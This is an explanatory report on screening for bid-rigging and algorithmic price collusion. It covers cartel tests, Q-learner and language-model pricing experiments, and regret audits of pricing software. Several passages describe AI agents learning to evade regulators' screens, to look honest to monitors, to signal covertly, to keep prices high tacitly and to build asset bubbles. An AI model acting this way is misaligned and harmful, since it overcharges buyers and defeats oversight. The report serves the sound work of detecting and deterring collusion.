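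Hiding the winning bid from the other members protected the ring from cheating. If a designated loser knows that the winner will bid $95,000, it can bid $94,999 and be sure of winning. If the winner's bid could be anything from $90,000 to $95,000, a cheat who bids $94,999 will probably lose, and the others will still find out, because the town publishes all the bids. The losers have to bid above the top of the range, so there is usually a gap between the winning bid and the rest. In a model fitted to the Kumatori bids, keeping the winning bid secret and random raised the ring's profits by as much as 56 per cent.

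A ring that is hiding from a screen has reason to leave a gap in every auction, whereas a ring that fears cheating needs one only when a contract is large enough to tempt a member to cheat. With the figures estimated for Kumatori, randomising became worthwhile only for contracts above about 330 million yen, while the median contract in Tsuchiura was worth about 10 million yen. This is evidence that the bidders were hiding from a screen, but it is weak because a less disciplined ring might need to randomise on much smaller contracts. The firms would be colluding under either explanation, so the choice between them matters less for the missing-bids test than for the claim that cartels adapt.

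### Agents that learn what passes

Human conspirators have to know about a screen, agree on how to respond and trust one another to do it. A learning agent needs only feedback, and it can adjust after every auction without being told that a screen exists.

Firms could unintentionally select agents that evade a screen. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a bidding agent in a simulated market, and 20 of them learn to keep prices high. As a precaution, its lawyers run the authority's own screen and discard every version it flags, including 16 of the 20. The company then picks the most profitable remaining version. Because collusion raises profits, this is likely to be one of the four colluding agents that the screen missed. The screen would then have no power against the agent in use, despite having 80 per cent power against the original colluding agents.

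*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem with monitoring agents' messages. Training agents to avoid signs of open collusion would encourage them to coordinate tacitly or through hidden signals instead. Experiments have shown that AI agents can learn to look honest to their monitors, and Idowu and colleagues list this among the open problems in preventing collusion.

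Feedback can also teach agents to compete, if it penalises the harm directly. In one experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing sellers, and a hidden regulator deducted a penalty from their profits that grew as they overcharged. The agents saw only the reduced profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.57 to 0.08. A search of the agents' written plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. Warning alone, by telling the agents that the market was monitored, lowered the average price only to 0.24. Each condition had just seven runs.

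The penalty worked on prices because the experiment's designer had written the formula for demand and could calculate the competitive price. An authority in a real market usually cannot calculate this price, which is why it uses screens. If it penalises a trace of collusion, such as a gap between bids, an agent may most easily learn to remove the trace and keep the collusive price.

Learning agents may also ignore the threats on which much of the theory depends. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined Q-learners that had settled on high prices. When they faced an opponent that punished price cuts, they undercut it anyway and put up with the punishment for good. If agents do not respond to threats, a cartel could not use a fine to keep them in line, so the break test would be less dangerous. But the collapse that Ortner and colleagues prove also relies on foresight, and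 a Q-learner will not lower its price today because of a test 275 auctions away.

Agents could also undermine the test on near-ties by making bids cheap to prepare. If a bid costs $25 instead of $2,500, an honest firm no longer needs a large profit on each job and may gain little from turning a narrow loss into a win. To keep the guarantee that honest firms have narrow losses in at most 10 per cent of auctions, the authority would have to count only losses by less than $2.50. A cartel could avoid those by keeping its bids $3 apart.

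### Honest bidders that bid badly

The guarantee that honest firms will pass a safe test applies only to firms that play their best response, and it can fail completely for an agent that bids badly.

Suppose an honest agent bids $6,000 above its costs on every $100,000 contract and wins 45 per cent of the time. Its average profit, before the $2,500 spent on preparing each bid, is $2,700. Bidding $250 less would have raised its win rate to 76 per cent and its average profit to $4,370. The agent is failing to learn from its defeats, not colluding with anyone. But it loses 31 per cent of its auctions by less than $250, which exceeds the 30 per cent limit.

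As the authority examines more auctions, a firm that plays its best response becomes less likely to fail, because bad luck averages out. This agent's error does not average out, so its failure becomes more certain.

This also brings back the threat that safe tests were supposed to remove. A firm can leave a cartel without fear of the fine because it can always switch to its best response. An agent that cannot work out its best response cannot do this, and rivals that know its habits could even bid just below it repeatedly until it fails the test.

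Some current agents are poor enough optimisers for this to matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports that DeepSeek-V3 failed a preliminary test in which it only had to set prices for a seller without competitors. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed, but when its instructions encouraged aggressive pricing, its prices did not rise above the competitive level in five of seven unregulated runs. Pricing too low does not suggest collusion, but it is not a best response either. The Q-learners in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* responded to rivals' prices in ways that were only weakly and inconsistently related to best responses.

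The problem weakens a legal argument for safe tests. Ortner and colleagues suggest that failing one is the kind of evidence American plaintiffs need under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, because competition cannot explain the failure. A firm whose agent failed could reply that the agent was incompetent. That defence would be more convincing if the agent also bid badly in markets where it had nobody to collude with.

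The authority could allow for mistakes by raising its limit, but colluding firms would benefit as well. With a limit of 45 per cent instead of 30, the two firms in the earlier example would have to separate their bids in only 10 per cent of auctions, and passing the test would cost them about $25 per auction instead of $100.

Chassang and Ortner propose correcting the agent instead. They would require firms to run a pricing agent inside a second program, a wrapper, which records what each price earned at each level of cost. The wrapper follows the agent's advice unless the firm would have earned more by consistently replacing one price with another, in which case it makes the change. This would gradually stop an honest but clumsy agent from making costly mistakes. It would also stop a colluding agent from keeping prices high, because a seller that holds back from a profitable price cut for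 fear of retaliation misses the kind of profit that the wrapper corrects for. The mathematical guarantee holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long that would be in a realistic market. The wrapper could also hinder a firm with good reasons to sacrifice profit now, such as one that prices low to gain experience.

### Staying ahead of adaptation

If firms know the dates of the window, they can collude before it and stop during it. An authority can prevent this by testing at random dates, and Ortner and colleagues note that their main results still hold in that case. However, random dates do not make an unsafe test safe. In the price-break example, a price war would still leave a jump in the record whenever the authority looked, so the firms could still use it as a threat.

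An authority can also flag a firm for failing either of two tests. If both tests are safe, the combined rule is safe too, and its false-positive rate is at most the sum of theirs. Combining the tests for near-ties and missing bids would restrict a cartel more than either test alone, since together they flag bids that are too close and bids that stay too far from the winner. Some cartels would still pass both. Bajari and Ye's ring, which multiplies honest bids by 1.1, leaves ordinary margins, and *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that agents can coordinate even when each agent's bids look competitive on their own.

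A safe test can also make an unsafe one usable. The authority might begin with a quick screen, such as one for unusually high prices, and apply a safe test only to the firms the screen flags. If the authority investigates only firms that fail both, an honest firm that plays its best response is as well protected as under the safe test alone. Combining the tests lowers power, because a cartel that passes either one escapes.

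Stored records let an authority use tests that did not exist when the firms placed their bids. Chassang and colleagues did this with national auctions held from 2001 to 2006. A learning agent cannot train against a test that does not exist yet. To use later tests, the authority has to keep the losing bids and link them to the firm rather than to a version of its software. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can replace a sanctioned agent with a slightly modified copy, which would start with a clean record if the bids were linked only to the software.

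Even if a company never includes a screen in an agent's reward, discarding the agents that the screen flags has the same effect as training if it happens often enough. The company could use some screens during development and hold others back for a final check. If an agent failed that check, the company would need to find out why before building another, because trying new versions until one passed would make the check part of the selection. An authority could also keep its own screens secret so that companies cannot select agents that pass them, but firms that do not know about a test have no reason to change their behaviour in advance. Safe tests can be published without giving a cartel a new threat, although publishing them shows the cartel what to avoid.

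Buyers can also make collusion harder without detecting it. In the Kumatori model, random winning bids help a ring only because the town publishes every bid, which exposes cheats who lose. Publishing only the winning bid would remove this benefit, and the authority could still keep the other bids for its tests. Another option is to make auction outcomes less predictable. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids fell significantly when Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation began to include subjective scores in its choice of winner. They think this happened partly because the ring found it harder to tell whether a member had disobeyed. Choosing winners partly by lottery might have a similar effect, but concerns about transparency prevent governments from doing so openly.

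## Language-model agents in experimental markets

Every cartel that economists have used to test their screens was run by people. The evidence on whether AI agents collude comes mostly from simulated markets, where a program stands in for the customers and agents set the prices. Experimenters then compare the results with what competition would produce.

### The collusion index

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learners sell competing products that cost $1 a unit to make. In each period both agents chose one of 15 prices between $1.43 and $1.97, and then saw what the other had charged. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

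e^((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25) + e^((2 − p₂) ÷ 0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 controls how attached customers are to one product. The smaller it is, the more customers a seller loses by charging slightly more than its rival.

Each agent remembered the last pair of prices, so its table of estimated profits covered 225 situations. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just used. The new estimate was 85 per cent of the old one plus 15 per cent of the sum of the profit just earned and 0.95 times the best estimate in the new situation. The agents chose at random at first and gradually came to rely on their tables. They had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

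To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each seller earns when each sets its best price given the other's. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. The table shows both profits, calculated from the demand formula for 100 customers.

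| Price charged by both | Units each sells | Profit of each | Collusion index | Same scale, using prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 47.1 | $22.29 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.70 | 43.5 | $30.42 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5 | $33.75 | 1 | 1 |
| $2.40 | 14.4 | $20.13 | −0.19 | 2.1 |

At $1.70 the index is (30.42 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.71. A price halfway to the monopoly level brings in 71 per cent of the extra profit because profit changes little near its peak. The index is misleading when sellers price too far above the monopoly level, as in the last row. They lose so many customers that they earn less than they would under competition, so the index is negative even though buyers are paying more than a cartel would charge.

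The index averaged 0.85 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, 0.64 with three sellers, and 0.56 with four. It dropped to 0.16 when they made the agents care much less about future profit, which should make collusion impossible to sustain. That is close to competition, since the lowest available price above the competitive one gives an index of about 0.12.

In a typical setting, the agents needed 850,000 periods before their behaviour stopped changing, which would take more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs.

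### Forcing one agent to cut its price

High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to learn to compete. Economists count high prices as collusion only if punishment keeps them up, so Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment in a forced-deviation trial. Once prices had settled, they made one agent charge less for a single period, then let both agents follow their tables again.

Suppose both agents had settled at $1.78, one of the most common outcomes. Each earns $32.30 per period under the demand formula. If the experimenter forces one of them down to $1.58, it earns $35.46 that period. In the next period the other agent cuts its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly $1.54. The agent that was forced to cut also prices near that level, so its profit drops to about $25. In most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods, and both prices returned to their earlier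 levels. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases.

The size of the rival's cut is weak evidence, because a seller that cared only about its immediate profit would charge about $1.52 against a rival at $1.58. The return to $1.78 seems to be stronger evidence, because two such sellers would have kept their prices low.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* repeated the trial on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and found the same pattern. The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other agent still cut its price, and prices then recovered as before, although a cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even agents with randomly filled tables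 returned to their old prices 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly.

The researchers then calculated the most profitable way to play against each agent's fixed table. Playing that way would have earned the other agent 17.5 per cent more on average. The single forced price cut did not raise profit, but a better-planned departure from the high price would have. So the agents kept their prices high because they had never tried the more profitable alternatives. In five pairs trained to the stricter stopping rule that Calvano and colleagues used, the missed gain was 10.4 per cent.

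The collusion also depended on the partner. On the price version of the scale, pairs that had learned together averaged 0.67. When the researchers matched agents from different pairs and switched off learning, the average fell to 0.13. An investigator who tested one firm's agent against an unfamiliar opponent might therefore see nearly competitive prices, even though the agent was overcharging alongside its usual rival. Replacing one firm's agent would disrupt the collusion, but perhaps only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues matched agents that had not learned together and left learning on, profits collapsed and then partly recovered.

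The two studies agree that prices were well above the competitive level, which would harm buyers under either explanation. They disagree about what the forced-deviation trial can prove. Researchers who use the trial as evidence of a punishment scheme should also force a price rise and check whether the response differs.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market. In each of 300 periods, each seller's model received its costs, up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. The agents were not given the demand formula or told that the rival was a computer program. Their prompt was to maximise the user's long-run profit.

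The researchers first tested five models as a seller without competitors. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price, so they used it for the main experiment. This step matters because a model that cannot find that price may overcharge through incompetence.

The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first was an instruction to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt referred to collusion or price wars. Under the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was $1.69 and the average profit was $28.62, which gives a collusion index of 0.55. Under the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. An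 instruction that profit now is better than profit later, which ought to weaken collusion, left the average price at about $1.69.

Fish and colleagues estimated how closely each agent's price followed its rival's price in the previous period, without forcing any price cuts. Under the first prompt, when the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower. Under the second, the response was about a fifth as large. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But competing sellers also follow each other's prices. Under the demand formula, a seller maximizing only its immediate profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 4 cents. The high price level is much better evidence of collusion than the response. The agents' written plans are another kind of evidence, though only 239 of their 88,419 sentences mention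 a price war.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment under the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, both still above the competitive level. The collusion index was 0.43 measured by profit and 0.70 measured by price. Such a gap arises when sellers charge different prices or exceed the monopoly price in some runs.

The same thing happened in auctions where two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the full value and leave no profit. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per auction. Perfect collusion, with both bidding almost nothing and each winning half the time, would have earned them nearly 50 per cent, so their collusion index was about 0.23. Agents told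 that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent. One line in a private prompt accounted for most of the difference in profit, and a seller looking at the bids could not tell which line the bidders had received.

### Sellers that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of letting agents send messages. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In half of the sessions, the sellers could message one another every round.

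| Sellers (all GPT-4.1) | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Could not send messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Could send messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, and a warning of monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers with messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices drew closer together, but they earned less in total. Each sale brought in more money, so they must have made far fewer sales. The difference in profit is uncertain because there were only ten sessions of each kind and the results varied widely. To apply pressure, the prompt included a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that did not keep up their margins. With this note, monitoring had almost no effect on prices.

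Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But with five buyers and five sellers who each trade one lot per round, all five trades can take place at any price in that range, so any of those prices is consistent with competition. An average of $90.52 is therefore not by itself a sign of collusion. The evidence for collusion in this experiment comes mainly from what the sellers wrote.

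The sellers who tried to coordinate made lower profits, so an investigator who relied on profits would have picked the wrong group. Human cartels can also fail, and a failed attempt to fix prices is still an offence in many countries.

### Four models in one market

In most of these experiments, every seller ran the same model. Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares markets in which sellers use models from different companies. Lee placed four sellers in a larger version of the same market, where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. He used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. He ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, and counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

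| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
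| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

The all-GPT market had the lowest index and the highest prices. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted well above the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. An authority that measured only profits would mistake this for fierce competition. Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini runs, where all four sellers opened at $3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as stable cooperation.

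Every Gemini agent in every run opened at $3.00, and every Claude agent at $2.50. Four firms that had never dealt with one another would therefore have opened at the same price just because they had bought the same model. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving, except in markets with GPT agents. In the later periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. Claude agents did so only 18 per cent of the time. High prices lasted without much retaliation, as expected from the audit of the Q-learners.

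The sellers that kept prices up gained less than the sellers that undercut them. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. An investigator looking for the firm that leads prices upwards would miss the firm that profits more, which might never have raised its price.

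The differences between the four models are large and statistically significant, but the effects of mixing them are less certain. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On Lee's main test, no particular mixture's effect remained significant after he corrected for the number of mixtures he had tested. The ranking of the models will also go out of date quickly, because the companies replace these models every few months.

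### Speculators that build a bubble

Agents can also manipulate a market without fixing a price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who have private information about an asset's value. They make more money if they all trade cautiously, because heavy trading reveals what they know. The simulated agents learned to trade cautiously without communicating.

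Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, describes two ways the agents reached high profits. In one, they followed a price-triggered strategy, trading aggressively if the price suggested that another agent had stopped cooperating. In the other, which appeared when prices were very noisy, they gave up aggressive trading too readily because of how they learned. He calls this "artificial stupidity". Both left the market less liquid and its prices less informative. As with the Q-learners, high profits could come from a threat or from a failure to learn, and the prices look much the same in both cases.

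In later work the three researchers gave the speculators the ability to plan ahead. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the abstract of a talk on this work, describes a market with three kinds of trader. Some investors follow trends, buying what has risen and selling what has fallen. Arbitrageurs bet against wrong prices but have limited money. The rest are a few informed AI speculators.

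Suppose the speculators know that a share is worth $100 (these numbers are invented). They all start buying, and the price rises to $104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $112. The arbitrageurs bet on a fall until their money runs out. The speculators then sell at around $112 to the trend-followers, who mistook the earlier buying for good news, and the price drops back to $100. The speculators can do this without exchanging messages or posting false bids.

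In the simulation, the experimenter can see the bubble because the true value is part of the program. A regulator would see several traders who bought early and sold near the top, which skilled or lucky traders also do. Several honest funds may buy at once because they have read the same report. Bubbles can also form without a plan. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studied AI agents in experimental asset markets and found that changes to the prompt altered the size of the bubbles. The speculators could make themselves harder to spot by taking turns to buy, but they would lose some profit because the scheme works by trading in tandem. These results come from models and simulations and do not show that any such scheme has taken place. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that language-model agents are already in financial markets and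 that some trade with real money.

### Outside the laboratory

Experimenters set demand and costs, so they know the competitive price exactly. An authority has to estimate it, and small errors can change the verdict. Suppose it observes two sellers charging $1.70 in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. If each unit costs $1.00, the collusion index is 0.71. If each unit costs $1.26, then $1.70 is the competitive price and the index is 0. The index would also be 0 if the cost were $1.00 but customers were more attached to their preferred product, with 0.42 in the demand formula instead of 0.25. Sales figures would help to estimate demand, but only if prices have varied enough to show how customers respond.

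The forced-deviation trial is also out of reach unless the authority can run the firms' agents.

Researchers who study live markets mostly compare prices before and after firms adopt pricing software, or between places where different numbers of firms have it, which avoids estimating the competitive price. The German petrol study did both. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that the rise in margins there took about two years to emerge, similar to the time found in a study of collusion between people.

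Lee's review also covers Musolff (2022), which documented patterns in automatic repricing on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023), which found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. The second finding is a reason for caution when interpreting higher prices after adoption, because prices can rise even if some sellers have no algorithm.

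Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups rose faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at other firms. However, firms that expect to be able to charge more may be more eager to buy the software.

None of these studies can show whether the software learned to collude as the laboratory agents did, because the researchers seldom know what the software does. Calvano and colleagues cite a sample of best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Many such programs follow simple rules written by people, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software said their algorithms learn by themselves.

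Language models are a newer pricing tool. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the businesses that have adopted generative AI for pricing. If prices in those markets rise as slowly as they did at German petrol stations, a comparison made in the first year after adoption would find little, even if the agents were gradually moving towards collusion.

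## Auditing a pricing algorithm from its own sales data

An authority can look for collusion without first working out the competitive price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses only the audited seller's own records. The seller's algorithm logs each price it charges, how much it sells, and the probability with which it chose that price. An auditor then estimates how much more the seller could have earned by changing its prices in a consistent way. A competing seller should find and take such gains, so one that passes them up month after month may be keeping its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same.

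The algorithm's logs include the probability with which it chose each price, which outsiders cannot see in the market record. But the auditor does not need the program or any information about how rivals set their prices.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a shop buys phone cables for $1 and sells four a day at $2, making a profit of $4. At $1.80 it would sell six and make $4.80, so by staying at $2 it gives up 80 cents a day. Economists call this amount the shop's regret.

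Real shops change their prices, which makes regret harder to define. Suppose half of a shop's days are quiet and half are busy, and it charges $2 on quiet days and $3 on busy ones. The table shows what it could have earned at each of four prices.

| Price | Sales, quiet day | Profit, quiet day | Sales, busy day | Profit, busy day | Average profit if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | 6 | $4.80 | 13 | $10.40 | $7.60 |
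| $2.00 | 4 | $4.00 | 12 | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| $2.70 | 0 | $0 | 10 | $17.00 | $8.50 |
| $3.00 | 0 | $0 | 8 | $16.00 | $8.00 |

The shop overcharges on both kinds of day, but the simpler measure misses this. It compares what the shop makes with what it would have made by charging the best single price every day, here $2.70. The shop makes $10 a day on average, more than the $8.50 it would have made at $2.70, so by this measure it has no regret.

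Calibrated regret compares the shop's profit with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. Replacing every $2 with $1.80 would have gained 80 cents on each quiet day, and replacing every $3 with $2.70 would have gained $1 on each busy day. Averaged over all days, the calibrated regret is 90 cents. The auditor doesn't need to know which days were busy, because the shop charged $2 on quiet days and $3 on busy ones.

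In general, let c be the seller's cost, πₜ(p) the probability that it charges p in round t, and xₜ(p) what it would sell at that price. Over T rounds, its calibrated regret is

Σₚ max_q (1 ÷ T) × Σₜ πₜ(p) × [(q − c) × xₜ(q) − (p − c) × xₜ(p)].

The part in square brackets is the gain from charging q instead of p. For each price p, the auditor finds the replacement q with the largest total gain over all rounds, then adds up these gains across prices. Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as non-collusive if this sum shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

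The shop in the example knew which days would be busy, and the auditor did not. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the simpler measure fails even when sellers have no such knowledge. Many standard learning algorithms add up what each price would have earned so far and mostly charge the price with the highest total. After thousands of rounds these totals change slowly, so the algorithms are slow to react when a rival changes its behaviour, and the rival can exploit this. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which a rival does so. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price for a substantial share of the rounds and earn more than they could by competing, yet neither has any regret against the best single price.

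However, at least one of the sellers must have calibrated regret. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by consistently swapping one of its prices for another. Prices can move together in such an equilibrium, as hotel prices do when everyone knows that demand is higher during the week. The auditor therefore cannot tell from low regret whether prices move together because the sellers run the same model.

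The guarantee depends on auditing every seller. Hartline and colleagues cite work by Arunachaleswaran and others in which a seller with no calibrated regret still charges high prices because a rival has steered it into doing so. An authority that audited only the first seller would find nothing wrong. The rival would fail the audit because it gave up profit to steer the first seller.

### Estimating sales at prices the seller did not charge

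The log contains only the sales at the price the seller charged in each round. When an algorithm varies its prices at random, as many do, the auditor can estimate sales at the other prices. Suppose the cable shop's algorithm charges $2 with a probability of 90 per cent and $1.80 with a probability of 10 per cent. On a day when it charges $1.80 and sells six cables, the auditor divides six by 0.1 and records 60 for that price. On the other days the auditor records zero for $1.80. If the shop sells six cables every time it charges $1.80, 100 days will produce about ten entries of 60, an average of about six a day. Dividing by the probability also corrects for an algorithm that tries low prices mainly on quiet days, when a plain average would make them look less profitable than they are.

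The 2024 version of the audit worked only if the algorithm had some chance of charging every possible price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang dropped this requirement because an honest shop may have reasons to avoid some prices, for example by charging $2.99 but never $3.00. For a price that the algorithm had no chance of charging, the auditor uses the estimated sales at the next lower price that the algorithm might have charged. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes that every possible customer would have bought.

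These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the seller. They hardly matter for the shop that avoids $3.00, because assuming it would have sold as many items at $3.00 as at $2.99 adds only a cent per item to its regret. But a shop that charges $2 every day will fail the audit. If $2.20 is also on its list of possible prices, the auditor assumes that it would have sold four cables at $2.20 and made $4.80. The shop may know that it would have sold only two, but it has no data to prove it. Hartline and colleagues think the seller should have to produce the evidence, and they show that a more lenient audit could not reliably catch sellers with lasting regret.

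The auditor does not know the seller's cost either, so the auditor repeats the regret calculation for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result, which favours the seller. The auditor then adds a margin for error and compares the total with a limit.

The margin is what makes the audit demanding. Suppose the auditor wants to pass sellers whose regret is at most r per round and fail those whose regret is 2r or more, with a probability of error of at most α. Hartline and colleagues prove that this is possible if the number of rounds is at least

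2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × P ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, and π is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price it might charge. The formula assumes at most one sale per round.

The formula gives about 16.7 million rounds for five possible prices, each charged at least 10 per cent of the time, with a tolerated regret of 5 per cent of the highest price and a 5 per cent chance of error. A seller that changed its price once a minute would need almost 32 years to reach that number. With less than a quarter of those rounds, the margin alone exceeds the limit, so every seller fails regardless of how it set its prices. Reducing the tolerated regret to a tenth of its value requires a hundred times as many rounds.

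Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit therefore suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and they list a tighter bound as an open problem. The experiments with language-model sellers lasted only 200 or 300 periods, and a firm that asks a language model for a new price every morning would produce only 365 prices a year. Such a firm might also not know the probabilities with which the model chose its prices. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate them from the prices charged around the same time, provided that the algorithm's pricing behaviour changes slowly.

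### High prices that a higher cost would explain

An overcharging seller can pass the audit because the auditor accepts any plausible cost. For example, the cable shop's true cost on a quiet day is $1, but an auditor might also accept two other costs.

| Cost per cable | Profit at $2.00 (4 sold) | Profit at $1.80 (6 sold) | Regret at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $4.00 | $4.80 | $0.80 |
| $1.40 | $2.40 | $2.40 | $0 |
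| $1.50 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $0 |

Charging $2 is at least as profitable as charging $1.80 if each unit costs the shop $1.40 or more. The shop therefore passes the audit if the auditor considers a unit cost of $1.50 plausible, even though the shop actually pays only $1.

The elasticity test for Japanese bids did not have this weakness, because it flagged bids that were too low for any cost to explain. The cable shop's price is too high, and a higher cost would justify it.

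Hartline, Wang and Zhang checked whether this could happen without anyone misreporting a cost. They simulated two Q-learners selling competing products that cost 0.10 and 0.20 to make. Unlike the agents of Calvano and colleagues, these did not remember past prices. One buyer arrived in each round, valued each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and bought the better deal if either was worth its price. The sellers chose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. After a million rounds, most of the 100 runs had settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

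When the second seller charges 0.65, the first sells to about 34 per cent of buyers at 0.60 and would sell to about 44 per cent at 0.50. At its true cost of 0.10, the lower price would earn it 0.176 per round instead of 0.169. At a cost of 0.30, the higher price looks better because it would earn 0.102 instead of 0.088. The audit likewise estimated more regret for the first seller at its true cost (about 0.012) than at an assumed cost of 0.30 (about 0.003). If the limit were 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would fail the seller, but one who accepted a cost of 0.30 would pass it.

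These numbers also show why the audit needs so much data. The first seller's customers paid 20 per cent more than the competitive price, but its profit rose by only about 6 per cent, and the regret was smaller still. The comparison with 0.006 leaves out the margin for error, which by the formula would be about 150 after a million rounds, because the agents tried each unfavoured price only about once in 1,900 rounds. With that margin, the official test would have failed every seller in the simulation, including any that competed. The estimates seem to have been much more accurate than the formula guarantees, since the true regret varied with the assumed cost in a similar way.

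As a remedy, Hartline and colleagues propose investigating the seller and its market until the range of plausible costs is narrow. For the cable shop, a supplier's invoice would be enough. They also suggest requiring companies that sell pricing software to log the cost each customer enters. If the logged cost is 0.10, the auditor need not consider 0.30. A seller could enter a false cost to get higher prices, but this would leave a false record that an investigator could compare with its invoices.

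If firms discard the agents that fail the audit, the width of the accepted cost range determines how far prices can rise without any agent failing.

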